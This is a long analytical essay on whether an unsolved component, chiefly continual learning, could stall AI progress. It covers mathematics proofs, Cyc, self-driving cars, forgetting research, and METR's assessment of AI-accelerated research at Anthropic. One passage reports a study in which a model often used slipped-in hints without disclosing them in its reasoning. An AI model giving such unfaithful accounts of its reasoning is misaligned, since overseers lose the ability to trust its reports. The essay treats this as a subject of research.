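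Two of the most famous problems in mathematics were solved next. In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution since 2000. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann had posed it in 1859, 167 years earlier.

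*"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person if an agent's hour is worth a mathematician's. This was a huge, focused effort, but it used a general-purpose tool. Human specialists may also have contributed the central idea. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

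How long a problem has resisted one kind of effort may be a poor guide to how it will respond to another. For example, mathematicians' failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis was excellent evidence that it was hard for mathematicians, but it may be weak evidence that it was hard for other kinds of effort.

An open problem is not a component of intelligence, though, and AI's success in mathematics did not bring every other ability with it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and was right. In a later conversation, before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, he said a proof might connect two fields that nobody had connected, which suits a system that knows every field, or it might require a whole new theory. He doubted that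 an employer needs either skill from a video editor.

Sanderson also points out that progress within the Olympiad was uneven. By 2024 AI could solve its geometry problems by brute force, one of them in 19 seconds, but struggled with combinatorics, where the problems are more like puzzles. That year's exam happened to have two combinatorics problems. If one of them had been replaced with another geometry problem, AI would have won gold a year earlier than it did.

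### Cyc, self-driving cars and robot hands

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give computers common sense. His team wrote facts and rules, such as that people stay dead once they die, in a logical language. In the 1980s Lenat estimated that the job would take about 350 person-years. It took well over 1,000, and the team wrote tens of millions of statements. Cyc had some commercial uses, but Lenat had hoped it would eventually learn the rest by reading, and it never could.

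Cyc was an unusually focused project, but in nearly four decades it did not achieve its central aim of giving computers common sense. Language models then acquired common sense as a by-product of training to predict text. In 2025, GPT-5 scored nine out of ten on general knowledge, which includes common sense. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, who died in 2023, still argued that such models needed something like Cyc to be trustworthy, and they do make mistakes that a logical system would not. But as of late 2026, few researchers regard common sense as a reason to expect AI progress to stop.

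This is a problem for the argument for a stall. In 2015 a forecaster could have pointed to 30 years of focused effort that had produced very little. The fourth premise would have seemed well supported, and it would have been true of Cyc's method, but the conclusion would still have been false.

Self-driving cars also took much longer than promised, but they never stopped improving. In 2004 the American military research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, and the best one got about seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to use the technology within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. McKinsey estimated that the industry had spent about $100 billion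 in total by 2022.

Self-driving cars have improved steadily, according to reports that California requires from companies testing them. Waymo's safety drivers had to take over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015 and once every 30,000 miles in 2020. Better sensors, detailed maps, neural networks and millions of miles of practice all contributed, with no single discovery responsible for the improvement. By early 2026 Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week in several American cities. It still chooses and maps the areas where it operates, so driving wherever a person can drive remains unsolved.

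Robotic manipulation performs worst of the three. Industrial robots have repeated fixed movements since the 1960s, but handling unfamiliar objects is much harder. In 2019 OpenAI taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The hand solved about 60 per cent of ordinary scrambles and 20 per cent of the hardest. OpenAI closed its robotics team soon afterwards, citing a lack of training data.

Robotics also got help from outside the field. In 2023 Google built a robot controller, RT-2, on a model that had learned from text and pictures on the web. In situations absent from its robot training, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for its predecessor. Amazon said in 2025 that its Vulcan robot could handle about three quarters of the types of item in its warehouses. After more than half a century of work, robots in 2026 still lack human-level dexterity in an ordinary kitchen,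 but progress has been slow rather than stalled.

### The subfields that looked slowest

Hanson's experts had rated computer-assisted training, like robotic grasping, among the three slowest subfields, and the answer from 2013 implied a wait of over 2,000 years. Twelve years later, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with well-taught classes in a randomised trial of 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. That result is hard to reconcile with a wait of millennia, though one course at one selective university doesn't show that AI can teach every subject to everyone.

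The slowest of all was getting AI to explain itself in terms people understand. The easier half of that problem is largely solved, since language models now produce clear explanations of almost anything, including their own answers, but making sure those explanations are true remains unsolved. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

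Language models contributed to progress in all three subfields, though their developers were not trying to solve any of them. The experts may well have judged the past rate of progress correctly, but they could not have known that work elsewhere would change it.

### Choosing the cases

A list of famous AI successes includes only problems that AI has solved. A list of things AI still cannot do has the opposite bias, because people remove each problem once AI solves it, leaving only the failures.

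Lists made before people knew the outcome avoid both faults. One is Hanson's list of the three slowest subfields, all of which have since advanced, though none is finished. Another is Bouchard's list of six obstacles from November 2025, and AI has since made progress on at least one of them, generalisation. Both lists name abilities that looked especially hard, which if anything should have favoured the fourth premise. But the lists are short, and progress on an item doesn't mean it is solved.

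The fastest successes have come on tasks where a computer can check the answer. ARC Prize's 2025 analysis proposed that AI could reliably automate a task if the underlying model knew enough about the subject and the task gave a checkable signal of success. A computer can check a puzzle grid or a formal proof, so a model can practise millions of times without a human judge. Self-driving cars get such signals too, but some of them are crashes, and robots have to wait for real objects to fall. Problems with easy, automatic feedback are probably solved first, and those left over may be the ones without it. This is a good reason not to assume that every missing component will advance at the pace of mathematics in 2026. In continual learning, for example, the signal that a lesson was worth keeping may come weeks later.

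ARC Prize expects another gap of this kind. Faisal reports that its organisers think the best AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. They plan to release a fourth version of their benchmark in early 2027 that tests whether AI can invent new ideas.

### Nine components out of ten

Suppose a technology needs ten components. Over several decades, engineers have worked out nine of them, one after another, but have made no progress on the tenth. Is the technology still a long way off?

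Solving nine problems can make a field look likely to solve the tenth, and the earlier solutions may also make the last one easier. In Chollet's account of o3, for example, searching through chains of reasoning only works in a model that already has the knowledge to reason with. Once language models existed, a new way of training them was enough, whereas a researcher might previously have needed a complete theory of reasoning.

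But the tenth component is the one left unsolved, not a random draw from the ten. If engineers worked on all ten from the beginning, it is probably one of the hardest. How much harder it is than the others depends on how widely difficulty varies, which the nine successes do not establish.

Suppose a problem has ten components, each of which takes ten years to solve on average and has the same chance of being solved in any given year. If work on all ten starts at once, the first nine take about 19 years on average, or roughly two years each. The tenth then takes another ten years on average, about five times as long as the earlier pace would suggest, even though it is no harder than the others.

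Difficulty could instead vary much more, so that the chance of a component taking longer than a given time halves whenever that time doubles. In that case, if the ninth component arrives in year 20, the tenth has a 50% chance of taking until after year 40 and a 10% chance of taking until after year 200. A forecaster who has seen nine components solved and one still unsolved may not be able to tell which of these cases is real.

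The calculation changes if nobody had seriously tried the tenth component before. Engineers may have ignored it because it was useless without the other nine, in which case the lack of progress is weak evidence that it is difficult. The tenth component might also turn out to be several problems that engineers had mistaken for one, just as explaining an answer and explaining it truthfully turned out to be separate problems.

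Something like this has already happened in AI. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the obvious candidate for the tenth component was on-the-spot reasoning. Less than two years later, o3 beat the first ARC test, which measures that kind of reasoning. AGI did not follow at once, and lasting memory then seemed to be the missing piece.

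## Learning on the job as the main test case

A newly hired video editor may not be much use in the first month. After six months, the editor knows the employer's taste, the audience and many small things that nobody wrote down. Continual learning is this kind of lasting improvement, without the loss of earlier knowledge. AI is much worse at it than people are, which is why sceptics name it more often than any other missing component.

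They disagree with optimists about three of the five premises: whether AGI needs continual learning, whether research on it has made progress, and whether the problem will remain unsolved despite the money and people now devoted to it.

### Why a released model stops learning

A language model is a network of artificial neurons. Each connection between neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects another. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little until the model's output is good. The developers then freeze the weights and release the model, so it does not change as people use it. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, a chatbot can seem to remember a customer because its software keeps notes in a database and adds them to the model's input.

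Developers have good reasons not to update a model's weights after release. A model that learned from all its users would also learn from malicious ones. Safety tests, benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals apply only to the exact weights that were examined. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) therefore argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Storing a separate model for every customer would also be expensive, since a trillion weights take up a terabyte even at one byte each.

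The oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new can abruptly lose what it had learned before. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small networks in 1989.

A network with only two weights can show how this happens. Suppose it multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and both weights are 1. For the inputs 1 and 1 it gives 2, which is correct. It then has to learn that the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3, so training raises the first weight to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but for the inputs 1 and 1 it gives 4 instead of 2.

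The network could fit both examples with weights of 3 and −1, and training on them together would find those values. Training on the new example alone cannot find them, because its second input is 0, so changing the second weight doesn't affect the error. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the same process in large models, where updates that fit new text also change the internal representations that older knowledge depends on. Larger models may forget more, according to earlier work cited in *CLaaS* (2026), so scaling up might not help.

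Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn at all. The computer scientist Rich Sutton and his colleagues studied this "loss of plasticity". In one experiment, published in *Nature* in 2024, they trained a network on thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a far simpler linear model. Preventing forgetting might therefore not be enough for a system that has to learn for years.

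### Long contexts and written notes

The simplest remedy is to leave the weights fixed and give the model a record of its past experience to read. Models learn from their context window, the text they can take into account at one time. They get better at a task when they see a few examples of it.

The largest context windows at the start of 2026 held one to two million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. A job that generates 30,000 tokens of useful text per working day would produce about 3.75 million in six months, only two to four times what those windows could hold.

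The model has to store intermediate results in computer memory for every token in its context. For Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, these results take up about a third of a megabyte per token. A million tokens would take about 330 gigabytes for a single customer, which would fill more than four of the 80-gigabyte chips then in common use. Newer designs need much less memory, but the amount still grows with every month on the job.

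Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, that making contexts longer is an engineering problem, not a research problem. Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but little since, and that people report worse results when the input is very long. Amodei replied that the worse results may come from training a model on short contexts and then using it on long ones.

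A cheaper option is for the model to summarise its experience and read the summary later. Patel described the drawback in June 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) website. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement the two had worked out together, because its summary left out the reason for the change. He compared this with teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions about what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became.

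The comparison is persuasive for physical skills but less so for office work, much of which is already text. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which shows that a written record can help a great deal.

### Retraining more often

Developers can also keep training a model after its release and replace the old version every few weeks. They mix old examples with the new ones to limit forgetting, which would have prevented the forgetting in the network with two weights.

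Continued training on new data works well for general knowledge. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six models further on web pages from after their original cut-off dates. Five of the six also got better at questions about the period before the cut-off. New web pages repeat much of what older pages contained, so the models were rehearsing old knowledge while they learned. The quality of the new data mattered more than forgetting did.

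A model cannot learn from web pages what one particular employer wants, though. The programming tool Cursor comes closer, because its developers collect data from many users and update the model in batches. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, accepts this as continual learning but calls it very inefficient. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects that a user who wants to teach a model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others who want to teach it something else.

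Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes it practical to keep individual versions of a model. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a 10,000 by 10,000 table of weights, it might learn a 10,000 by 8 table and an 8 by 10,000 table, and add their product to the original. That takes 160,000 new numbers instead of 100 million. Transformer compares the size of a LoRA file to that of a short phone video, so a company could easily keep one for each customer. But Transformer cautions that the method suits small changes better than large new skills.

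### Changing the weights during use

The most ambitious remedy is for the model to adjust some of its own weights as it works. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on this approach and described the field as fast-growing. Some systems have a "sleep" phase in which they transfer recent experience from the context into the weights.

Google's Titans design adds a small memory network to a frozen model and updates it whenever the input is surprising. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead updates some of an ordinary language model's own weights while it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) tested a similar idea on models with 3 billion weights. As texts got longer, the predictions improved as much as those of a standard model that keeps the whole text available, and at 128,000 tokens the new method ran 2.7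 times faster. It was much worse at finding a particular detail in a long text. It also starts afresh with each new text, so it is closer to a more efficient context window than to a memory that lasts for months.

Two experiments from 2025 tested lasting changes. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta taught new trivia facts to a model with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any given word. They then checked how well it still answered a different set of questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent under ordinary training, which changes all the weights, and by 71 per cent with LoRA. When the researchers changed only the slots that the new facts used far more than general text does, the score fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

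In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes. The model read a short encyclopedia passage, wrote down what followed from it, trained on those notes, and then answered questions about the passage without seeing it.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 |
| The passage itself | 33.5 |
| Its own notes | 39.7 |
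| Notes by GPT-4.1, a stronger model | 46.3 |
| Its own notes, after practice at writing useful ones | 47.0 |

During practice, the model was rewarded for notes that led to better answers. But as it studied one passage after another, it gradually got worse at the earlier ones.

The benefit of notes over the bare passage fits a result from the following year. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared several training methods and found that, with all of them, varied examples did more than repetition to help a model use a new fact to answer unfamiliar questions. It also found that a model that behaved as though it had forgotten a fact sometimes still showed a trace of it in the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

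If the missing component is the ability to add facts without destroying old ones, the third premise is false, because cutting the loss from 89 to 11 per cent is substantial progress. But an editor learns more than a list of facts in six months on the job. The Meta model also had only about a billion weights. Google's HOPE, which some people hailed as a breakthrough in late 2025, had at most 1.3 billion, while Google's main model at the time had an estimated trillion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that HOPE probably just forgets a little less. He wants to see a system that gathers its own training data from new experiences and works out for itself what problem it is solving, which nobody has demonstrated.

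Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful in his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay. He thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI can do the same through reinforcement learning, but it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt. Greenblatt thinks these are both differences of degree and that AI is improving at both. If he is right, AI is weak at learning on the job, but further work can make it better.

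### Whether AGI needs to learn on the job

Patel made his best-known case that learning on the job resists effort in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying to train models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they will not. People do not have to rehearse every program they might use, so the need for such training suggested to him that the models lack the core of human learning.

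Patel expected the reply that it is more efficient to teach an AI model a skill once than to have every copy learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools, but thought most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. A biologist had told him about looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher who was there answered that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel argued that nobody would pay to build a training system for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

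The macrophage example is stronger than the argument from company spending. A company might train a model on Excel because customers will pay for it this year, even if it expects models to learn such things by themselves in two years. Its spending shows what models could not do in 2025, but gives little evidence of how long that limitation will last.

Amodei answered in February 2026 that broad training plus learning within the context "may just be enough". Language models did not generalise well until developers trained them on a broad sample of the web instead of a narrow range of text. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as its tasks become more varied. He grants that models need far more data than people, but points out that they start with random weights, whereas people are born with the results of evolution. In his view, training falls somewhere between evolution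 and individual learning, and learning in context resembles a weaker, shorter form of learning on the job.

Amodei's main evidence was programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code, and they rarely complain that the model hasn't spent a year at the company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of the work. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it means the model can get from its context what a new employee might need six months to learn.

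They are both right about programming, so their disagreement is about other jobs. Notes and long contexts can probably replace lasting learning where the relevant experience is written down or could be. An AI editor could study every past interview and the history of edits, and ask the staff questions, as Amodei suggests. The second premise is most plausible for skills that are hard to put into words.

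Even those may not require human-like learning if many copies of an AI do the same kind of work. A commenter on Patel's essay imagines a system that needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person but has tens of thousands of copies gathering it. With 10,000 copies, it would learn ten times as fast as one person. This would work for skills that many workplaces share, but not for learning one employer's unspoken preferences, because only one job provides the data, or for learning to win a war, because there are not 1,000 separate wars to practise in.

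So the second premise now applies only to skills that are specific to one workplace, hard to describe and necessary for AGI. Some such skills probably exist if AGI must be able to do nearly every office job, but an AI might meet OpenAI's looser definition without them.

### Whether it will resist effort

Researchers have worked on forgetting since 1989, but mostly in small networks. The largest companies had easier ways to improve their models, and Greenblatt thinks this is why, by mid-2025, few of them had tried more ambitious forms of learning after release. The researchers' apparent lack of success shows that the problem is hard for small academic groups, but there has been little focused effort to solve it at full scale.

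Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field has mostly been working on the wrong thing. He puts the fluent use of language at 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. He thinks the rest includes learning how the world works from one's own experience, forming new abstractions, and planning with them. He argues that no amount of training before release can be enough, because the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, and each system will keep encountering situations that nobody prepared it for.

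On this view several components are missing, which should favour a stall. Yet Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and describes the cure:

- Every weight gets its own step size, which controls how far one new example can move it. The system learns these step sizes as well, and most become tiny, so that new examples leave most old knowledge alone.
- The network keeps adding fresh units with random weights and retaining those that prove useful. This is the idea behind continual backpropagation, the method his group proposed for loss of plasticity.

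Javed says that developers could not add this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to try it, so they have a stake in the claim. Their published evidence comes from networks far smaller than a modern language model. But they have a plausible explanation of how rich companies could work hard on a soluble problem and still fail. A new approach would perform worse at first, and Javed thinks companies with products to sell cannot accept that. If he is right, failure at the large companies would be weaker evidence that the problem resists effort than it seems.

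Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, lists continual learning among the unsolved problems and still expects AGI around 2028 or 2029. He agrees with the sceptics that this component is missing but, unlike them, expects researchers to develop it.

Khoja and Hiscott set out the reasoning behind a similar forecast in October 2025. They divided possible advances into three sizes: routine engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, and paradigm shifts such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They looked for signs that each gap was already closing. On a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models had improved from 43.8 to 70.8 per cent in 15 months; the human average was 88.9. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 per cent of a set of obscure factual questions, but Anthropic's models gave far fewer. Sesame, a small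 company, had better voice models than the large AI companies, which suggested that the large companies were behind because they had given speech a low priority.

The method works less well where there had been no progress. On a test of whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did little better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott still classed this as routine engineering, arguing that general progress tends to improve every ability, but their evidence fits a component on which progress has stalled equally well.

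They classed continual learning as a standard breakthrough because the leading companies had made it a priority and Amodei had described several ideas close to existing methods, such as updating weights while the model works through its context. This is weak evidence for putting it in the middle category, since the people they relied on were selling AI and Amodei was describing ideas, not reporting results.

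Khoja gave even odds of a score above 95 per cent by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. These forecasts imply that if no model has reached that score by the end of 2028, there is a 60 per cent chance that one will in the next two years. The yearly chance nearly doubles, from about 20 per cent before the end of 2028 to about 37 per cent after it. Someone who took the possibility of a stall seriously would be inclined to lower the yearly chance after three years of failure, because the failure would be some evidence that the component was stuck.

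### What changed Patel's mind

Patel never expected a permanent stall. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does, in any office work. In December he thought that companies would soon release something they called continual learning, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years of gradual improvement. He also warned that once continual learning had improved, some other ability might turn out to be missing.

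By November 2026, Patel expected AI to be as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he explains that progress in mathematics persuaded him. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without, as far as anyone could tell, being able to ask deep new questions. He thinks this kind of ability suits AI research even better than mathematics, because a company mostly needs methods that measurably work and does not need to understand why they work.

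Eleven days later, Patel (2026) repeated in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He said that GPT-6 still could not be his video editor and that AI was worse than people at almost everything.

He gave up a different step. In December 2025 he had called it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. He now thinks that systems with this weakness could do enough research to remove it. This view outweighs his argument that the core of learning is missing but does not answer it. The second and third premises are about as strong as they were before he changed his mind. His new forecast depends on rejecting the fifth, that faster progress elsewhere will not lead to progress on the stuck component.

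The example of mathematics only partly answers Patel's old objection. It shows that a system can solve very hard problems without learning as people do, but there is no quick, automatic way to check whether a system has learned a job, as there is for a proof. Patel suggests quicker measures, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. GPT-6 Astra already does this well on the small games of ARC-AGI-3, but that doesn't show it could learn a job over six months.

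### What would settle it

A good test would put two copies of the same AI in the same job for six months. One copy would keep its experience however its developers chose, whether as notes, a long context or new weights. The testers would reset the other every evening. Judges who did not know which was which would then compare both with a person who started on the same day.

| Result after six months | What it would mean |
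|---|---|
| The copies are equally good, and worse than the person | AI learned nothing useful, as the third premise predicts |
| The copies are equally good, and match the person | AI learned nothing useful but did not need to, so the second premise fails for this job |
| The copy with experience is better, but behind the person | The component is improving, which suggests a later date for AGI and not a stall |
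| Only the copy with experience matches the person | AI can learn this job |

The test must include a copy of the model without experience on the job for comparison, because a newer model may be better from the first day. The job should also depend on knowledge nobody has written down, or the test will mostly measure how well the model reads.

A single bad result would not show that the component is stuck. The difference between the two copies would have to stay near zero over several generations of models, even after large companies had tried notes, frequent retraining and weight updates on their best systems, and after somebody had tried a new design like Sutton's at a comparable size.

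Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel's remark about his video editor, made in late November, suggests that this will prove wrong. Amodei saw a good chance of a solution by early 2028, and guessed that an AI could match an experienced video editor by early 2029 at the latest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, during 2027. Many of those games take people dozens of hours, so success at unfamiliar ones would be much better evidence of sustained learning than success at the short ARC games. Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040.

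If all these dates passed without progress, the optimists would have been too confident, but a stall would still not be the best explanation, because Patel's own 2025 estimates ranged from 2030 to 2035. If the two copies were still equally good in 2035, after ten years of well-funded work on several methods, the case for a stuck component would be strong.

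## Whether faster AI research can free a stuck component

The fifth premise is that faster progress on other components will not free the stuck one. It is most likely to fail through AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. If AI did most of the research on continual learning, ten years' worth of it could take far less time. Patel changed his forecast because he stopped believing the fifth premise.

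Skill at programming does not have to turn into lasting memory for the premise to fail. Once models can write code and run experiments well, a company can run thousands of copies and assign some of them to whatever its models still cannot do. Those copies may find a solution that human researchers missed. This works only if:

- more research raises the chance of solving the component
- the company can afford the experiments
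- researchers can recognise success, and preferably partial success
- AI can choose promising directions, or people can choose enough of them to keep the AI busy

### Ten times the effort

Suppose researchers working at today's pace have a 2 per cent chance each year of solving a component that is still unsolved. Their chance over ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18 per cent. If AI multiplies the effort by ten and all of it is as useful as the original, those ten years contain 100 years of work at today's pace, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 per cent.

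Larger research teams duplicate more of one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this by raising effort to a power λ, which is below one when there is duplication. If λ were 0.5, ten times the effort would count for only 3.2 times as much.

| Usefulness of the tenfold effort | Years of today's work done in ten years | Chance of success at 2 per cent a year | Chance of success at zero |
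|---|---|---|---|
| The extra effort adds nothing | 10 | 18 per cent | 0 |
| Much of it is duplication (λ = 0.5) | 32 | 47 per cent | 0 |
| All of it counts | 100 | 87 per cent | 0 |

The fifth premise holds if the yearly chance of success is zero or close to it. At 0.01 per cent a year, even 100 years of work would give only a 1 per cent chance. Saying the chance is that low is a strong claim, because it has to be true of every method anyone might try. Scaling up language models had almost no chance of solving the first ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, but a different way of training them succeeded within a few years.

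AI might also have no chance of solving the component even though people have some. If the solution needs a new kind of idea and AI can only recombine old ones, a million AI researchers could not find it themselves. They would still take over the programming, which would give people more time to think. If people could then put twice as much work into the component, the ten-year chance in the example would rise from 18 to 33 per cent.

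### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic, which let an outside group, METR, examine its internal records in 2026. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, records of code and of spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

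The main evidence METR could publish is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

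METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but would not explain why it lasted. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, without AI's contribution Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

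People still direct the work, and most of the gain comes from AI that assists them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is hard to reconcile with progress only doubling, unless the staff are exaggerating or the extra work runs into other limits, both of which are plausible. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

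Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that AI progress doubles when research staff work about five times as fast, and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model would require eight times. If either relationship held beyond that point, ten times the labour would make progress 2.2 to 2.7 times as fast. The ten-year chance in the example would then be 35 to 42 per cent, about double the chance without AI but far below 87 per cent.

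METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Outsiders cannot check the finding, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

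### Choosing the next experiment

Extra effort helps little if it goes into badly chosen experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments. It has eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI programmer, the same one in every run, carries it out on a single chip. The model then reads the results and proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

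Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt set the standard. A model that uses 20 hours of chip time to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2, because its choices have the same effect as doubling the time on the same chip.

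Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results has grown more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore become much quicker at matching an expert's results, but their ability to surpass those results has improved far more slowly. The slower trend is more relevant to a component that no expert has solved.

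The results also weaken Bouchard's argument that a system that cannot adapt from little data cannot do research. The models had to learn from a few experiments on problems with no published solution, and the newer ones kept learning for longer. After 30 hours of chip time, 43 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still found improvements, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's. An AI can evidently do useful research without lasting memory, though such memory would probably matter more in a programme lasting years.

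### An ability that starts at zero

Neither METR nor TasteVal measured progress on a previously stuck component. METR's index combines benchmark scores, which could have risen twice as fast while lasting memory stayed at zero. METR also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which would exclude learning an employer's unspoken preferences.

Even among abilities that benchmarks measure, progress has not sped up everywhere. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but it found no acceleration on an index made from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because developers had not been training models for such restricted conditions. If so, progress speeds up on the abilities developers target, and the speedup does not automatically spread to others.

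TasteVal excludes stuck problems by design. Jaffe and Sherburn accepted a task only if an expert could do far better than a naive solution within 40 hours of chip time. The benchmark therefore measures how efficiently AI makes progress where progress is possible, which may not be the case for a stuck component.

The researchers had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how much was new. None contained a structural part that was not already in the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent followed a known recipe, 72 per cent combined known parts, and 8 per cent modified a known part. Doing well on the tasks in 40 hours evidently did not require invention, so these results are weak evidence that AI can only recombine known methods.

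A rate of invention too low for this test to detect could still be useful. Zero out of 540 is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 180, and a company can run far more than 540 experiments, though it would then have to notice which one had worked.

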